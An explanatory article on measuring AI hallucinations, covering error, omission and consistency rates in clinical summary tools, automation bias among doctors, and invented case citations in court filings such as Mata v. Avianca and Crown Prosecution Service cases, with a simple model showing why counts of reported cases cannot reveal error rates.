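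The 12% in the headline is a share of "atomic content units", which are much the same as atomic claims. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 units and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary. Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts, but the measurement doesn't fully support this because doctors didn't check most of the flagged units.

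The researchers checked the detector against doctors' verdicts on 295 units, and the two agreed on 96.95%. If the detector disagreed with doctors equally often on the rest, the true rate could be between about 9% and 15%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the 295 units came from only five summaries.

The figure also doesn't measure omissions. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so a good summary doesn't need all of them, but a tool that uses so few could miss something important.

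The tool was also inconsistent. When it regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some of the differences may be harmless choices about what to include, but two doctors who looked up the same patient could get different information.

Yesil Science doesn't name the model behind the tool or give a test score for it, so we can't tell from this case whether a high score would have been misleading. A test of grounding in long records seems more relevant here than an exam in medical knowledge, which doesn't require a model to find the right facts among hundreds of notes.

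A ten-week pilot at Stanford had better results, according to the medical reference service epocrates (2026). Grolleau and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of hospital stays and concluded that such tools may carry minimal safety risk and may reduce burnout among doctors, even though the time saved was modest. They didn't extend this conclusion to every product, and Hughes, writing for TechTarget, quotes their warning that companies are adding language models to hospital software while "often prioritizing speed over validation".

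The safety results in the Stanford pilot came from the doctors who used the summaries, so they depend on those doctors noticing errors. A pilot at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, suggests that doctors may miss some. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of those written by doctors. But when senior doctors reviewed the notes, they flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones. The junior doctors may have trusted the drafts because they were well written, just as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study trusted assertive answers.

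In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors rated 133 of 208 AI summaries of real patients' notes as positive and 75 as negative. Their complaints included errors, missing information and length. A summary that contains mistakes can therefore still be useful to a doctor who knows the patient, but the benefit depends on someone checking it.

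### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have the most public record of failing to check model output. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about material that a model made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Charlotin normally includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, but also includes some where the use of AI was only alleged.

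The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT, then less than a year old, for legal research. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with quotations and internal references. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations.

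In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He imposed the fine mainly because they defended the invented cases after others had raised doubts, rather than for the original mistake.

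ChatGPT's text was untruthful but looked enough like real court opinions that the lawyers filed it. A multiple-choice law exam couldn't have predicted this, because it doesn't require citations. A claim-by-claim test such as FActScore, which found many unsupported claims in biographies ChatGPT wrote that year, would have been a better warning.

Similar errors still reach the courts. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes a High Court judgment from October 2026 about the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a child. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a case that doesn't exist. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

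The false citation was discovered only after the CPS gave its written reasons to the child's lawyers in October. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome. The *Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search. Nobody has named the product, so the error can't be compared with a benchmark score.

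Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the CPS had cited fictitious cases before. In an extradition case, it cited two decisions that don't exist, and a junior barrister copied them into a second document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the court had these citations when it considered whether to allow the appeal, and nobody noticed they were fictitious. The barrister questioned them later, shortly before the other side did.

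### What the number of cases can show

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. This number has no denominator, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. Suppose they write $N$ filings in a given period. The number of recorded cases is then

$$C = N \times e \times u \times d$$

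where $e$ is the share of filings in which the model invents a citation, $u$ is the share of those that people submit without correcting it, and $d$ is the share of the submitted errors that end up in the database. For that, someone has to spot the error, a judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision.

Suppose that people submit a fifth of the invented citations uncorrected and a fifth of those reach the database. Then 400 cases could come from a million filings with an error rate of 1%, or from 100,000 filings with an error rate of 10%. The number of cases alone is therefore not enough to estimate the error rate.

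Changes over time are only slightly easier to interpret. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Meanwhile, the use of AI seems to have grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

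If use grew while cases fell, at least one of the other three factors must have fallen. Models may invent fewer citations, lawyers may check them more carefully, or judges may write less often about an error that no longer surprises them. The latest figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Some errors may also have become harder to catch, since models with web search on HalluHard rarely cited sources that don't exist but still misrepresented real ones.

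The number of reported cases also varies by source. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 entries for the UK, including suspected and disputed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau's total also covers faults other than hallucinations, such as a police officer's request that Copilot write a victim's statement to be as "tear-jerking" as possible.

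People without a lawyer account for 64% of Lee's entries, and lawyers or their firms for 18%. As Lee points out, this doesn't show that people without a lawyer make more errors per filing written with AI. They may use AI more often, and they have less access to the databases where a lawyer could check a citation. Charlotin covers American courts better than others because their records are easier to get, so American courts don't necessarily see more invented cases.

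Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, there aren't that many cases. He may be right, given how many filings courts receive. To find out, researchers would have to take a random sample of filings, identify those written with AI help, and check every citation in them, including those that no opponent or judge had questioned.
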